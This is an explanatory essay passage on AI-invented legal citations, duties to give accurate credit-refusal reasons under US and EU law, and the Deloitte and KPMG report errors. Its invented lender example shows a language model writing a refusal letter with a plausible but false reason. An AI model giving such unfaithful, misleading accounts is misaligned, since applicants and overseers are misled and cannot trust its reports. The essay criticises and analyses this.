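Part of the fall may disappear as more decisions come to light. The database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October and gained 150 in the next six weeks. At most 117 of those can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 belong to earlier periods, and the counts for recent quarters are evidently still rising. The total for 2026 is also well above the total for 2025. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

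Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". The barrister Matthew Lee, who tracks British cases, is more concerned. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) writes that he knew of two or three in February 2025 and expected the technology to have largely solved the problem by now. His collection, which includes suspected and disputed cases, has since reached 100. These counts can't show who is right, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many errors went unnoticed.

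Courts also catch some kinds of error more easily than others, so the errors they notice are not a representative sample. Legal Reader summarises an analysis of 3,609 of these errors by the company LawDistrict. It found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are the easiest of these to catch, so if newer models invent fewer of them, the total could fall while errors that are harder to spot become a larger share.

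### Why the duty suits lawyers

A duty to check works fairly well in court because citations there are unusually easy for lawyers to check. Lawyers are trained to read judgments and can normally access them. Most judgments are public, and a citation gives the exact volume and page. By contrast, the researchers who audited AI search couldn't retrieve more than a third of the pages the models cited.

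Opposing lawyers also check a lawyer's work for mistakes. Avianca's lawyers had a strong incentive to look for the cases cited in Mata's filing, and the search took them two weeks. An ordinary user has no opponent to check her assistant's answers.

Even so, the duty covers whether a citation supports the claim, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. If a case does establish the rule and no later court has overruled it, the judge has no reason to care whether the citation is post-rationalised, because the rule gets its authority from the court that decided the case. For the same reason, judges don't ask lawyers how they found their cases.

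The cases a model leaves out can matter, though. Schwartz asked ChatGPT only for cases in which a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Even if it had supplied real ones, reading them would not have told him whether other courts had decided the opposite. A lawyer is supposed to search for opposing cases too, and the other side will usually raise any he misses, so the court's procedure makes up for the citations not showing how the model selected them.

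Schwartz had practiced law for about 30 years, but his firm described him as completely unfamiliar with the bankruptcy issue, so on that question he was close to being a non-expert user despite his training. He could still have found out that *Varghese* did not exist, and the court held him responsible for not doing so.

### Litigants without lawyers

Rule 11 applies in the same words to an "unrepresented party", a person who goes to court without a lawyer. Such people make up most of the recorded cases in several countries:

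| Collection | Entries | People without a lawyer | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Vaquill's count of Charlotin's data, October 2026 | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| United Kingdom, Lee, October 2026 | 100 | 64% | 18% |
| Australia, Hindustan Times | 295 | 81% | not given |

The Australian figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*, an article by researchers who keep their own database and use a wider definition that includes real but irrelevant law. Lee's category includes lawyers who represent themselves and companies with no lawyer. None of these shares shows that people without lawyers make more errors per filing, as Lee points out about his own. Lawyers are also catching up in number of US entries, with 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

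Many people have no lawyer because they can't afford one. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, says it is not surprising that they depend on free or cheap AI tools, but it is a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them.

Suppose the tenant sues her landlord for keeping her deposit, representing herself and citing four cases from a chatbot. She can look up each citation on a free website, as Schwartz could have. That takes a few minutes and no legal knowledge, and it will probably expose an invented case. Courts could reasonably expect this check of anyone who has been told that chatbots invent cases.

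Finding out whether a real case supports her is much harder. Magesh and colleagues give an example in which Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that sleeping or camping without permission on state land in Missouri was a misdemeanour. The Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down in *Byrd*, but the decision also describes the law. A non-expert may well stop after reading the description, and even a careful reading of it could make them more confident in the false claim.

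In another of their examples, reading the whole cited judgment would not have revealed the error. Lexis+ AI gave an outdated test for abortion restrictions and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. The test came from an older case that *Reynolds* described and the Supreme Court had since overruled. LexisNexis's own marker beside *Reynolds* was positive. To see the problem, a reader had to know about a third case that the answer did not mention.

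The words "reasonable under the circumstances" let a judge expect less of the tenant than of a lawyer. But even if she avoids sanctions, her claim can still fail if it rests on a case that doesn't support it. The landlord's lawyer may well find the error, and will use it against her. A client with a lawyer benefits from that lawyer's training when the lawyer checks citations before filing. The tenant has the same duty to check but lacks the training, and she bears the loss if she misses an error.

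Checking citations also wouldn't help her decide whether she should be in court. The Hindustan Times article describes a former employee of the supermarket chain Aldi who claimed unfair dismissal in Australia with arguments from an AI tool. The tribunal ordered him to pay A$1,230 in costs because he should have realised that his claim would fail. The article also mentions two unpublished studies of US civil courts, which found large increases in filings by people who represent themselves with AI. The success rates of people who represent themselves were already low and apparently haven't changed.

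## Credit refusals: the duty to give reasons

A litigant has to check the sources in her own filing, but when a lender turns down an application for credit, the law requires the lender to give the applicant its reasons. In the United States, this duty dates from the 1970s, and it requires the reasons to be accurate as well as convincing.

Suppose the tenant, still waiting for her old deposit, applies for a loan to pay the deposit on her next home, and the lender refuses.

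### What an American lender has to tell her

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is a US federal law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, sets out what lenders must do to comply. Once the tenant's application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify her of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires these to be the principal reasons, and the lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

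The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if she can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender can't replace it with a reason that sounds more sensible.

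The reasons also have to come from the stage she failed. If the lender refused her because of her score, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. If she passed the scoring stage but a loan officer refused her, the reasons must be factors the officer reviewed. If her score was neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer refused her after further review, the notice must give reasons from both stages.

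The commentary's requirements for usefulness are much weaker. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that she has lived at her address too briefly. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

### From the score to the reasons

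The tenant's lender uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. An applicant needs 600 points, and she scored 560. In this invented example, the lender also knows how applicants score on average:

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Points lost | Average of applicants who barely passed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 95 | 140 | 45 | 112 | 17 |
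| Recent applications | 110 | 130 | 20 | 128 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 145 | 160 | 15 | 152 | 7 |
| Income | 210 | 215 | 5 | 210 | 0 |
| Total | 560 | 645 | 85 | 602 | 42 |

Card utilisation is the share of her credit card limits that she is using. The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results. One way is to pick the factors on which she scored furthest below the average of all applicants. By that method, the reasons for her refusal are card utilisation, recent applications and a short credit history. She lost only 5 points on income, and an average income would have brought her score to 565, which would still have led to a refusal.

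The other method compares her with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The same three factors come out on top, but recent applications rank first by a single point, and she loses nothing on income. So a lender that always lists four reasons would have some basis for naming income under the first method but none under the second, although the decision is the same.

The reasons don't tell her what would have reversed the decision. Suppose she owes $4,500 on cards with a combined limit of $5,000. The scorecard gives 95 points to people who use 80% or more of their limit, 115 below 80%, 135 below 50% and 150 below 30%. If she had owed less than $2,500, she would have had at least 135 points for utilisation instead of 95, and at least 600 in all. The lender could therefore have told her, "If your card balances had been below $2,500, we would have approved the loan."

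Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without having to follow the model's internal workings. Let *x* be the applicant's data, *f* the model's score and *y*′ the score she needs. The method looks for altered data *x*′ that minimise

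λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises large changes to the data. Raising λ puts more weight on reaching the target. The search finds a small change that would have been enough to reach it.

There is usually more than one such change. If the tenant had scored the average on recent applications, credit history and income, she would have gained 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 points and also reached exactly 600, without paying off any of her card debt. In that combination, she does need the 5 points for income. But she can't lengthen her credit history at will, so the first explanation is more useful to her.

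Meeting the conditions in a counterfactual also doesn't guarantee approval, because the application the lender has just refused may count as a recent application when she tries again. If she pays her cards down to $2,400 but loses even one point for the earlier application, the lender will refuse her at 599. Getting the balance below $1,500 would give her 15 points to spare.

### A letter that gives the wrong reason

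Now suppose that the lender has a language model write its refusal letters. The software passes the model her application and the decision, but not the points. The model writes:

"Thank you for applying. We reviewed your circumstances carefully, and your current income does not support a loan of this size. If your income rises, we would be glad to consider a new application."

The model never saw the scorecard, so it could not have taken this reason from it. It probably gave low income as the reason because that is common in refusal letters and fits the figures on her form. This post-hoc explanation is wrong and could cost her money. She might work extra shifts for six months, raise her income to the average, gain 5 points and be refused again, while still paying interest on the card debt that accounted for most of her lost points.

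She can't detect the error from the letter. The letter is clear, polite and about her, and it agrees with what she already knows, that she doesn't earn much. It is also partly true, since her income did lower her score by a few points. The correct reason is in a table that the lender doesn't share with her. Palod and colleagues' readers found one-sided explanations like this letter the most helpful.

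The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit score to tell her up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. If that list starts with card utilisation, she may distrust the letter for mentioning only income. But a credit bureau's score and the lender's own scorecard can weigh things differently, so the mismatch doesn't prove the letter wrong. According to the CFPB, listing those key factors doesn't fulfil the duty to give reasons for the refusal itself.

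An employee with access to the scorecard could find the mistake in a minute. Better still, ordinary software could choose the reasons from the points and insert them in fixed wording, as in the three-line summary of the traveller's flight change, even if a model wrote the greeting.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB used to address this problem explicitly. When it announced *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, it told lenders that use complex algorithms that they too had to give specific and accurate reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it said that lenders could not pick a reason from the checklist on the agency's own sample forms if none of the reasons there was accurate. In one of the circular's examples, an algorithm turns someone down because of her profession, but the lender tells her that her income is insufficient. The tenant's letter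 contains much the same mistake.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, so neither is in force. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) reports that they were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, and explains how consumers' lawyers can still use them in court.

The withdrawal has a limited effect because the circulars interpreted a duty already in Regulation B. In August 2026, the commentary still required accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. Lenders and applicants lost a plain official statement that the requirement covers such models.

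The CFPB may have reissued its guidance on complex algorithms. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026), who runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, writes that the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03" on the subject on 5 May 2026. However, the number and content he describes are so similar to those of Circular 2022-03 that he may have confused the two, and a lender should find the document itself before relying on it.

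### Rule changes and enforcement in 2026

The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B mainly concern discrimination, not the notices. According to the agency's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the final rule of 22 April removed the "effects test", which asks whether a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July, and the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes a lawsuit seeking to overturn it.

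The change still affects how much a notice can achieve. The tenant can learn from an accurate notice that card utilisation counted against her, but not whether the lender's rule on utilisation turns away one ethnic group far more often than another, because finding that out requires examining many decisions together. The CFPB has closed every examination and investigation that relied on this approach, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026). But Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their support for such cases.

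Bank regulators have also rewritten their guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announces guidance that the OCC issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April. The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, which would normally include a statistically derived scorecard. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It would therefore apply to the tenant's score but not to the model that wrote her letter. The agencies also rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

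The exclusion is less important than it sounds because the new guidance isn't enforceable. The OCC states that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* points out that the other rules on what banks do with AI output haven't changed, and Regulation B is one of them. The regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, so more guidance may follow.

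It is unclear whether anyone checks the letters. The CFPB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026) describes cutting its examinations of companies by at least 50% and closing about 40% of pending investigations. It mentions adverse action notices, the formal name for refusal notices, as part of a campaign against "debanking", in which banks turn customers away for their politics, religion or lawful business. That campaign is unlikely to help an applicant refused because of her card debt.

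ECOA also lets applicants bring their own lawsuits against lenders. But the tenant would first have to suspect that the reason in her letter was false, and nothing in the letter suggests that.

### What an applicant can ask for in the EU

In the European Union, the main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must still let an applicant get a human involved, state her case and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her ask whether such a decision was made and obtain "meaningful information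 about the logic involved".

The word "solely" left room for evasion. Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency and make the final decision themselves. The agency could then argue that it had not made the decision, and the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights of the individual factors as a trade secret. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding. An agency can therefore owe an explanation even though the lender sent the refusal. National courts have to establish how strongly the lender relied on the score,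 which an applicant can't easily show.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies.

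The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one about the tenant's $2,500. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, much as the American commentary does. The demand for intelligibility adds a requirement about usefulness that the commentary lacks.

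The agency can't withhold an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR. Counterfactual explanations reduce this conflict, because the sentence about $2,500 reveals only one threshold in the scorecard. A competitor who collected thousands of such sentences might still reconstruct much of the scorecard.

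The GDPR right of access has a practical weakness that the American duty doesn't share. The person has to ask, and the company normally has a month to answer. An American lender has to give its reasons with the refusal or at least tell the applicant that she can have them.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most of the Act's listed high-risk systems, including those for credit. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer, here the lender, to explain clearly what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

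Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, such as a loan officer's decision to approve or refuse a loan based on the system's output. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, so Article 86 may add little for ordinary loans.

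The safest reading is that applicants can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the logging duties, also moved the other high-risk rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027. Although Article 86 is in a different chapter, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

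### Reasons are approximations too

The tenant's scorecard is easy to explain because her points add up. Many lenders use machine-learning models in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The reasons in a notice then come from a second calculation that only approximates the model's.

Suppose that such a model gives another applicant 565 points when he needs 600. It takes off 40 points because he has both high card utilisation and a short credit history, and would take off nothing for either one alone. It takes off another 25 for recent applications. A common method, based on what are called Shapley values, corrects the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the gains. If the lender corrects utilisation before history, utilisation gains 40 points and history gains nothing. In the opposite order, history gains 40 and utilisation nothing. The method therefore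 assigns 20 points to each:

(40 + 0) / 2 = 20

Recent applications now rank first, with 25 points, but correcting them would leave his score at 590, and he would be refused again. Correcting either of the other two factors alone would bring it to 605. The ranking fairly summarizes how the model divided up the loss. A counterfactual explanation would help him more here, although it would mention only one of the factors that counted.

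Accurate notices can also be too vague to act on. "Card utilisation" is an acceptable reason under the American commentary, but an applicant who has never heard the term may not realise that her balances are too high. She also can't tell from it that $2,500 is the figure that matters.

### When a language model makes or advises the decision

A language model that makes the decision has no table of points to compare. If a lender gives the model an application, bank statements and the applicant's messages and asks for a decision with reasons, those reasons may leave out what decided the outcome, as in the hint experiments. Regulation B still requires the lender to name the factors that actually determined the decision, so the lender can't safely copy the model's reasons into the notice.

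The lender can instead run a counterfactual test, because it has the application, controls the input and can repeat the run as often as it likes. Suppose the model refuses the tenant in 19 of 20 runs. It refuses her in 4 of 20 when her card balances are changed to $2,400, and in 18 of 20 when her income is raised to the average. Card debt is then a principal reason for the refusal and income isn't, regardless of the reasons the model writes.

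This kind of testing works less well for a language model than for a scorecard. A scorecard has a fixed list of factors, while a language model may respond to anything in the text, including a spelling mistake or a remark about a recent illness, and the lender will test only the influences it thinks of. The model's decisions may also vary at random. If it refuses an applicant in 11 of 20 runs on identical input, part of the true reason is chance, and no lender will want to state in a notice that another run might have led to approval. A lender that gets such results shouldn't be using the model to decide.

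Perhaps more often, a model will advise the person who makes the decision. For example, the model reads the applicant's file and writes a one-page memo recommending refusal, and a loan officer agrees. The CFPB requires reasons based on the factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker actually reviewed. An officer who read only the memo reviewed only the factors it included. If the memo discusses income but omits card debt, the officer can honestly give income as the reason, even if the card debt led the model to recommend refusal.

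The commentary's rules for mixed systems suggest a better answer. Under those rules, the lender must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed, and if officers almost always follow the memo, she failed at the model's stage. The *SCHUFA* ruling follows similar logic, although it concerned a score that one company supplied to another. Article 86 will eventually require the lender to describe the model's role too. The question would be easier to settle if the officer opened the file before reading the memo, because the reasons would then be the officer's own.

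The tenant who received the letter about income can write back and ask which factors counted most and what would have changed the result. An American lender has to answer the first question accurately but doesn't have to answer the second.

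## AI-written reports and labels on generated content

The publisher of a report does not owe its readers reasons the way a lender owes them to a tenant directly affected by its decision. Publishers usually offer footnotes instead. Critics often also call for disclosure when a language model has helped to write a report, and several governments now require it for some kinds of AI-generated content. In an Australian case, Deloitte supplied both footnotes and a disclosure, but readers could not rely on either.

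### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte for A$440,000 to review the IT system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The final report is dated 4 July 2025. Three days earlier, according to emails that DEWR later released, an official sent Deloitte a list of formatting faults, most of them broken links in the footnotes, but did not question whether any cited work existed.

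Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* says that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report. He noticed a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, that he had never heard of and whose title he thought sounded preposterous. Crawford confirmed that she had written neither of the two books the report attributed to her. A cited article by Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist, and one by Terry Carney was real but had a different title.

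Rudge considered an invented quotation from a judge more serious, because it misstated the law to the government. The report quoted "Justice Davis" at paragraphs 25 and 26 of a case about automated welfare debts. The judge's name is Davies, and her orders don't contain the quotation and are too short to have a paragraph 25 or 26. A reader needed Rudge's knowledge to doubt the book on sight, but anyone could have found this error by opening the orders.

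Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September 2025 to the Department of Finance. At the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist to shorten a summary of the court case and to "complete and format citations". They reviewed the output but missed some of the mistakes.

If Deloitte's account is right, the tools altered the references after people had written the argument. Completing a citation, unlike formatting one, requires details that may be missing from the input, and a model will readily generate plausible ones. But Deloitte says staff also gave the tool their complete source list, so it is odd that the tool produced a book that wasn't on it. Deloitte also had an interest in saying that AI did not affect its findings.

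The corrections give another reason for doubt. The invented book was cited in six footnotes, with page ranges between 45 and 125. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same real book chapter and gave no page numbers. It replaced the invented Adams article on social security with a real article of hers about the office of Australia's information commissioner and another work, on regulation. These works may support the sentences to some extent, but it is hard to believe that the report's writers had relied on them. This looks like post-rationalisation by consultants instead of a model. Rudge made a similar complaint about the revised report, where several real references sometimes replaced a single invented one.

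DEWR's staff then checked the references themselves. Their spreadsheet records whether they could find each work and whether its details were right, and they caught errors as small as two authors' first names being swapped. The spreadsheet has no column for whether a work supports the sentence that cites it. The staff also accepted a web address that ends with the department's domain name repeated three times, each followed by "+2", which is probably left over from a chatbot's citation buttons.

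### The refund and the disclosure

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. In a reply that DEWR has released, a deputy secretary wrote that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never said that AI caused them. She also asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, citing the quality of the report and Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte withdrew its claim four days after her reply. Deloitte (2025) later apologised and accepted that staff had not followed its review processes. The report's recommendations did not change.

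The revised report, released on 3 October, disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which DEWR had approved for analysing the system's software code. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* points out that the disclosure didn't mention the tools Deloitte blamed for the false references. The disclosure was true, but it pointed readers to the wrong part of the work. In *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*, Jacobs wrote that the code analysis had produced the inaccurate references, a natural conclusion for someone who had only the disclosure to go on.

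A fuller disclosure would not have corrected the footnotes either. In a later report for the Western Australian government on merging three universities, Deloitte stated that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, summarising a Guardian investigation, says that this report also contained invented references. The report gave the total of $514 million and $145 million as $399 million instead of $659 million. Nobody has established that AI caused the arithmetic error, but readers can check the sum without knowing the cause. The state suspended Deloitte from most of its government work for three months and demanded the whole A$166,000 fee back, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

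### KPMG's citations and the company that counted them

In June 2026, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, challenged an October 2025 report by the accounting firm KPMG on how businesses use AI agents. GPTZero found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources and the other 40 had fake titles, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

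The "fake" citations were faulty in different ways. According to GPTZero's breakdown, reported by Enterprise DNA, 28 referred to real sources but paraphrased their titles and invented other details. A patient reader might therefore have found the sources behind 33 of the 45 citations. Page (2026), in *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations*, describes the faulty citations as mangled, partly fabricated or too vague to verify.

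Worse, the report's case studies made untrue claims about the use of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the Financial Times verified the errors and all four organisations disputed the claims.

KPMG took the report down and said it was reviewing how the report was published. It also said it expects staff to check AI output and verify sources, according to The Executive Brief's *Only 5 of KPMG's 45 citations check out, GPTZero says*. KPMG's response doesn't establish whether AI wrote the citations.

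GPTZero's investigators used the company's own tool, Hallucination Check, according to their report in the AI Incident Database. The tool searches for each cited work and flags those it can't match. A person then has to check the flagged works, because an old or unpublished work may be real but not online. GPTZero profits from alarm about false citations, so its choice of words and targets deserves some suspicion. But anyone can verify its count by looking for the 45 works. Its claim that AI produced the errors is an inference from their pattern. People also get titles wrong, though they rarely do so for 40 works out of 45.

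### What the labelling laws require

Three sets of rules now deal with generated content:

| Rules | Who must act | What they must do | Do they cover text? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI, and deployers who publish certain content | Providers mark output so that software can detect it; deployers tell the audience | Yes, with exemptions | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
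| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms, and users who post generated content | Add visible labels and a hidden record in the file | Yes | None of their own; regulators apply existing laws |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden record in the file, offer a visible label, and provide a free detection tool | No, only images, video and audio | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

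Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to mark their output, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

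A consultancy in the EU that published a report like Deloitte's could probably rely on that exemption, since Deloitte's staff reviewed the AI output and the firm put its name to the result. The provider's duty to mark output has an exception for AI that assists with editing, according to Weil's *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026), and formatting citations might well fall under it. The exemption for reviewed text is sensible because it leaves an identifiable person or company responsible for the content. But Article 50 doesn't require the reviewer to open the sources, whereas court rules in effect require lawyers to do so.

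On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with Article 50. Garina (2026) writes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that providers and deployers can sign their own parts separately. The Commission has since recognised the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods meet Article 50.

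The first draft of the code called for several layers of marking, such as metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content) and a watermark, so that one might survive if somebody removed the other. A text watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, which software can detect but a reader can't. The final code accepts a single layer for plain text that can't carry metadata, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. It also introduces an EU icon built around the letters "AI", sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making marking systems work together, and makes it optional to show people where content came from.

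China's measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require more of platforms. A platform must check uploaded files for the hidden record and, if it finds one, label the post as AI-generated. If there is no record but the user declares the content to be generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated. This is more informative than a yes-or-no label because the wording reflects the strength of the evidence.

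California's law has applied since 2 August 2026, after an amendment postponed it from January. The hidden record must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The version number could help an engineer rerun the model. Neither the Californian record nor the Chinese one has to include the user's request, the documents in the model's input or the grounds for any claim.

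### How a signed provenance record works

The best-known format for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Products show these records to users as "Content Credentials". Here "provenance" means the history of a file, not the origin of a statement in an AI answer.

When software creates or edits a file, it writes down a set of assertions, for example that a generative model made the image on 3 May. It also computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the content changes. It puts the assertions and the hash into a record and signs the record with a secret key. Write *F* for the file's content, *H* for the hash function, *A* for the assertions and *k* for the key:

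record = (*A*, *H*(*F*)), signature = Sign(*k*, record)

A program that checks the file computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses a public key, which comes with a certificate naming the signer, to confirm that the signature was made with the matching secret key. If somebody alters the image by one pixel or rewrites the date, a check fails. When software edits the file legitimately, it adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one, so a file can carry its history.

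A valid signature shows who signed the assertions and that the content hasn't changed since, but not whether the assertions are true, so a checker has to decide which signers to trust. If Deloitte had signed the PDF of its July report and recorded every AI tool its staff used, the signature would have been valid and the history complete, but the footnotes would still have cited a book that Crawford never wrote.

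The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, many websites strip metadata when they resize an upload, and a paragraph copied out of a PDF doesn't carry the record with it. A watermark can survive some of this and point to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. Because records are lost so often, a missing one is very weak evidence that a person made the content.

### How readers respond to an AI label

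*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

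So the label made people more doubtful without helping them tell accurate headlines from inaccurate ones. Some doubt is reasonable if readers know that a source makes many mistakes, but these readers also doubted accurate headlines more.

Labels may have even less effect on arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy. One group saw a label saying that an AI wrote the message, another saw a label crediting a human expert, and a third saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the messages shifted opinions by similar amounts in all three groups. That may be sensible, since an argument is no weaker because a machine wrote it, but it means that a label offers little protection against a persuasive message with false facts in it.

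### Is disclosure of origin enough?

A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because a camera was there, so a picture generated by a model is not evidence. But whether a written claim is true doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. To find out whether "Landlords have 30 days to return a deposit" is true, a reader needs the statute.

People who want the law to require only that content be labeled as AI-generated have some good arguments. Software can label anything, including a song or a cartoon, for which a list of sources would make no sense. Regulators can check for a label without judging whether the content is true, a judgment many people would rather not leave to them. Requiring sources could also produce more bad footnotes. KPMG's report had 45 citations and looked better researched than it was.

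The last argument is weaker than it seems, because both firms were caught through their footnotes. Rudge started with a book title, and GPTZero had 45 entries to look up. If Deloitte had published the same claims with an AI label and no references, Rudge would have had far less to check. A law that requires a label but no sources might encourage a cautious firm to drop its footnotes.

The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, with a summary tagged "AI generated". The summary says that GPTZero found fake footnotes in four reports from PwC, whose researchers ran one of the audits of AI research reports. The tag discloses that AI wrote the summary and may make a reader more careful, but to check either the number of reports or the fake footnotes, she has to find GPTZero's findings or the reports themselves.

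Factual content that other people will act on therefore needs sources as well as any label. The citations should be detailed enough for readers to find the passage, and someone at the publisher should have opened each source. This need not cost much. The original Deloitte report listed 141 works, and checking them at 20 minutes each would have taken 47 hours, or about six working days on a A$440,000 contract. Finding out that a work doesn't exist would take less than 20 minutes, though checking whether a long book supports an argument would take more.

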